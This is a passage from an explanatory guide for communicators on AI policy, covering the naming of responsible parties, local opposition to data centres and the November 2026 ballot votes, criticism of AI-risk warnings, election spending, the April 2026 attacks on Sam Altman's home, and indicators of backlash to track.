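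This is a strong argument for naming someone, but it doesn't determine whom to name. A campaign against Altman might get an apology, which OpenAI has already given, while its competitors go on testing agents the same way. Attacking a famous executive can also turn a question about reporting deadlines into one about that person's politics. A campaign for a reporting law could instead name the minister who will choose the deadline and any company that lobbies to lengthen it. The minister and the companies can do something about the problem, and supporters can see whether they do.

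Reporters have no need to mobilise anyone, but they do have a duty to name people in some circumstances. A text should name a person or company when:

- they made the decision that mattered, or had a duty and failed to carry it out
- they knew of the danger, or misled others about it, and there is evidence for this
- readers need the name to protect themselves, seek compensation or decide how to vote
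- leaving the name out would cast suspicion on others or hide a pattern of similar conduct

A sentence about an institution should describe what it did and include its explanation. A reporter can state as fact that "OpenAI emailed a public mailbox", but needs evidence of intent to write that "OpenAI buried the news". By these standards, an article about the Medicare breach has to name OpenAI and Services Australia, but has no reason to name the employee who checked the mailbox. Altman's meeting with Marles is worth reporting if the article adds that it is unclear whether he knew, and a reporter should ask him.

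## Recognising and limiting backlash over AI

By late 2026 two kinds of backlash over AI had reached American elections. Residents fought data centres, which house the computers that run AI, while commentators and President Trump attacked people who warn about AI. The same voter can take part in both by opposing a nearby data centre and dismissing talk of extinction as hysteria.

### Opposition to data centres

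In March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear plant in a similarly worded Gallup question. In August, a poll published by Heatmap found that 75 per cent opposed local data centres, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

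When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and electricity. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Worries about AI itself came up less often. However, an experiment by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute suggests that AI matters more than these answers imply. *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) compared reactions to data centres, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, and concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge data centres by what they think of the AI industry. Both findings could be right, since someone who dislikes AI may cite water use because it is easier to defend at a planning meeting.

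State and local governments responded with moratoria (temporary bans). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium, which could last up to a year, according to AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that it covers projects needing more than 50 megawatts, while the legislature passed a bill that set the threshold at 20. Technology companies said investment would go elsewhere, and a plumbers' union said the order would kill jobs. Maine's governor had vetoed a similar measure because it would have blocked a project in a town struggling after its mill closed. In October, Oregon's governor told regulators to stop issuing pollution permits to data centres until the following July, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium*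 (2026).

#### The votes of 3 November

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). The one exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

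The New Republic incorrectly reported in a headline that ten states had "all voted to ban" data centres. The measures were local, North Dakota's only contest went against limits, and many of the other measures were not bans. The most common approach in the Midwest was to limit electricity demand, usually to 25 megawatts, or roughly what 20,000 American homes use. Some moratoria lasted only 180 days. In the article itself, The New Republic counted at least six places that had voted to ban construction. An accurate headline, such as "Voters back limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests", would have been almost as short.

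These contests were also unrepresentative of American communities. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so they tended to appear where opponents had already organised. National polls are better evidence of what the country thinks.

The issue's effect on other races is harder to judge. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy in a Wisconsin poll before the election. Like other questions about a single issue, the exit-poll question probably overstates the issue's importance. Democrats who wanted a moratorium won the governorships of Texas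 and Georgia, but they also campaigned on many other issues.

Estimates of the effect on construction differ widely. The National Security Institute says public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should come online by 2027. The estimates may differ partly because opponents can stop a project without a ban, for instance by persuading the developer to withdraw. A blocked project may also reappear in another state.

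### The case against the people who warn

Shortly before the midterms, an opinion column in Townhall, a conservative American outlet, described fear of AI as a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the danger. It compared this fear to the Salem witch trials and the response to COVID-19. As evidence that opinion had changed suddenly, it compared a recent poll on whether AI could destroy humanity with a December 2025 poll on data centres. Because the two polls covered different questions, comparing them cannot show a change in opinion.

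The columnist nevertheless accepts that some AI rules are necessary and that a chatbot should not tell a troubled teenager how to harm herself. A useful reply would start with this agreement, then give the evidence for the larger risks. Calling the columnist a "denier" would not answer a complaint about proportion.

The column also accuses Elon Musk of seeking "regulatory capture" by calling for a slowdown. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. For example, a costly licence required of every AI developer would be a small expense for a rich company but might ruin a new rival. A slowdown could similarly protect whichever company was ahead.

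The charge that AI regulation keeps out small competitors can be checked against a specific rule by asking who would pay for it and who would be exempt. The reporting laws in New York and California apply to developers of the most advanced models, so they are a poor way to keep small competitors out. If a rule would profit the company that asks for it, a writer should say so and look for independent evidence of the danger.

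#### Election money

The super PAC Leading the Future said it had raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The PAC named Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safeguards. The Economist, in an editorial that Mint republished, reported that rival AI donors had put tens of millions of dollars into a Manhattan congressional race. These figures are early or partial and don't cover the whole campaign.

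Some larger spending figures are less informative. Capital B reports that Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, but the money went to Republicans and conservative groups as well as to candidates who support AI. Musk had also called for a slowdown, so counting the whole sum as spending against AI safety would be misleading. Capital B also quotes a claim by Data Center Resistance, a group with a stake in the dispute, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners on the ballot measures by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, the companies and their allies achieved very little with the money.

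### The attacks of April 2026

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and set an outside gate alight. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who authorities say went on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges.

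According to court filings, the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home had written that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". AP's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that authorities allege he travelled to California intending to kill Altman. His lawyer says that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a court heard in July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not then seeking it. No court had ruled on his intent by that hearing. Both accounts could be true, since his beliefs about AI could explain the choice of target and illness could explain the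 violence.

*Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire also struck Altman's home days later. The timing alone does not show that the shooting was related to AI. The week before, someone had fired into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat, but police gave no details about a suspect or motive (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If the note was genuine, that attack arose from a planning dispute, not from warnings about extinction.

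#### Did extreme language contribute?

After the petrol bomb attack, Altman asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. An OpenAI spokesperson said there was no place for violence against anyone, whichever side of the debate they were on. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, condemned the attack.

People who blame the rhetoric for violence have a plausible argument. Someone who believes that a named person is about to kill everyone, and that no law can stop it, may conclude that violence is self-defence. Such a message can reach millions of people, and an attack could follow if even one of them reasons this way.

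But many people think extinction is likely without becoming violent. More than a quarter of voters in The Argument's poll held this belief, which would be tens of millions of people, so the belief alone predicts almost nothing about who will be violent. Nobody can say whether the April 2026 attack would have happened without the warnings. If a risk is real, the possibility that an unstable person will hear about it is a poor reason to conceal it from everyone else.

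Writers can still drop the parts of a message that make violence seem reasonable while keeping the warning. Compare these two versions:

- "Sam Altman is going to murder your children, and nobody in Washington will stop him."
- "Some researchers think the systems that OpenAI and its rivals are trying to build could cause human extinction. Congress could require independent tests before companies release them."

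The second version is just as frank about how bad the outcome could be, but it drops the claim that one man intends that outcome and gives frightened readers something lawful to ask for.

### Whether backlash does harm or good

The Economist considers the backlash dangerous because AI could raise incomes, help find cures and improve education. It fears that countries that severely restrict computing power will fall permanently behind, and it compares the backlash to the one that held back mRNA vaccine research during the pandemic. It also wants strict regulation to address AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism, partly because this would weaken the case for banning AI indiscriminately.

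An essay in City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, makes a similar case and calls for a bipartisan coalition in favour of AI. Its best evidence is a large study of customer-support staff, in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among the least experienced. Local limits would prevent such gains only if they made AI scarce or expensive, and the delayed 2.3 gigawatts is small compared with the 38 on the way. The loss of large benefits is therefore a forecast that depends on whether opposition spreads from local sites to whole states and to the use of AI.

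Others see public anger as the only force likely to produce rules, because companies can outspend campaigners and politicians ignore issues that voters rank low. The data-centre dispute partly supports this view. New York and Oregon acted after residents had organised, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed seven laws on data centres in September, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. But "only" is too strong. American states required the hepatitis B vaccine with little public pressure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a duty to report incidents in Australia, though it is unclear whether they would support a strict one.

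Another view is that voters' anger leads to hasty rules aimed at the wrong target. A 25-megawatt limit on data centres does not test whether a model can help someone make a virus. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fall under the limit. National Law Review adds that restrictions may help the owners of existing data centres, who will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

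For a resident who objects to noise or higher bills, though, the building is the right target. The rules are misdirected only if their supporters expect them to make AI safer.

### Signs to track

Communicators who wait for a national dispute before looking for backlash will notice it too late to do much about it. The signs in the table are easier to track if someone records them from the start.

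| Sign | How to measure it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A widening party gap | One pollster's question, repeated in the same words | Comparing different questions |
| Insulting labels | Uses per 1,000 AI articles in a fixed set of outlets | Counting quotations and people who use the label for themselves |
| Threats and attacks | Police reports and charges, sorted by established motive | Assuming that every attack on an AI executive is about AI |
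| Party-line votes | Gap between the parties' "yes" votes on each bill | Leaving out bills that failed |

#### A widening party gap

In March 2026, Gallup found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed a local data centre, with 56 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans strongly opposed. These figures offer a baseline for tracking any future partisan split, which may show first in how strongly people feel.

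A change in the gap is harder to detect than the gap itself, because both polls contain error. If the margin on the gap is 8 points in each poll, as in the AP-NORC example earlier, the margin on the change is √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points. Gallup's 17-point gap could appear to grow to 25 points by chance. Three or four polls that all move in the same direction are better evidence than one large change between two polls.

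Comparisons between polls are often careless. City Journal writes that opposition to local data centres rose by more than 30 points in less than a year to reach Gallup's figure, but Gallup had never asked the question before, so the earlier figure must come from a different poll. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) is better evidence that opposition has grown, because it draws on a series of surveys by one firm.

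If the gap widens, communicators can look for speakers from the party that is losing interest and remove party cues from the text. The experiments on climate messages and on people who break with their party partly support this advice, though none tested it on AI over several years.

#### Insulting labels

Fortune called the suspect in the Altman case "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in its headline for an AP report, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). That stretches an already loose label to cover a man accused of attempted murder. Labels matter most when news outlets start to use them in their own words, and when one party's outlets use them much more than the other's.

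Failed predictions make such labels easier to apply, so forecasts need a date, a probability and an outcome that anyone can check. "AI is about to destroy office work" has none of these. A better version is: "We think there is a 30 per cent chance that more than one in ten American office workers will be unemployed at the end of 2028." If that does not happen, the organisation should say so as prominently as it made the forecast.

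A single miss would not show that a 30 per cent forecast was bad, since events with that probability should fail to happen 70 per cent of the time. Several forecasts together provide better evidence. If ten unrelated events each had a 30 per cent chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. A forecaster with that record has probably been too gloomy and should lower the next estimate. However, forecasts about AI are often related, so ten misses may be much weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

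Some evidence supports admitting uncertainty and correcting errors openly. In their experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty as a number reduced trust only slightly. In a 2021 study, Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues found that people had more trust in researchers who criticised their own earlier work. Whether open corrections would also reduce insults is a matter of judgement, because a hostile commentator can quote a correction as proof of failure.

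#### Threats and attacks

Groups that warn about AI should record threats against themselves, companies and officials, and report serious ones to the police. Attacks are rare enough that two in a month may be a coincidence, so a yearly count is more useful than a monthly one.

After an attack, a campaign group should reject the violence in the first sentence of its statement. It could say, "We condemn this attack. Nobody should threaten or hurt people because of their work on AI." Arguments about AI risk can wait for another day, because "we condemn this, but people are understandably frightened" sounds like an excuse. The group should also not guess at the suspect's motive or state of mind.

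The moral case for publicly condemning violence does not depend on how doing so affects public opinion, but some research is relevant to that effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in 2018 that violence by protesters made people see them as less reasonable and support them less. In experiments published in 2022, the same researchers found that a radical faction could increase support for a moderate one in the same movement, apparently because the moderates looked better by comparison. This suggests that a peaceful group gains from being clearly separate from a violent one. The experiments did not test whether public condemnation achieves that separation.

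#### Party-line votes

A 60-point gap between the parties' votes on an AI bill is hard to interpret without knowing the usual gap in the same legislature, where the parties may divide over almost everything. On data-centre policy, politicians may be dividing faster than voters. Hochul's Republican opponent rejected a statewide moratorium, and President Trump has said that communities which refuse data centres will become "backwards and poor", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Yet the conservative group Humans First toured the country to campaign against data centres.

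When a bill starts to divide the parties, the hearing records may show which part caused the trouble. Campaigners can then put that part in a separate bill, or decide that it is worth the fight. The advice to keep grievances separate applies to leaflets too. A group that fears extinction might be tempted to write:

- "Stop the data centre. It will drain our water, raise our bills and bring human extinction closer."

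The extinction claim is weak here, because the developer can build somewhere else. The water claim may be weak as well. The Economist calls worries about water "confected" and says that American data centres use much less than golf courses do. A national total says little about one dry town, but a group that has not checked the local figures could lose the argument over water and then find that nobody trusts it on extinction. A safer leaflet would ask for one thing that the council can provide:

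- "Ask the council to publish how much water and electricity the data centre would use, and who would pay for new power lines, before it votes."

Brodeur and colleagues found a spillover from AI's environmental harm to pessimism about AI in general. This gives a group that wants safety tests but also hopes hospitals will use AI another reason to be cautious about combining grievances. No study has yet tested whether keeping them apart makes a partisan split less likely.
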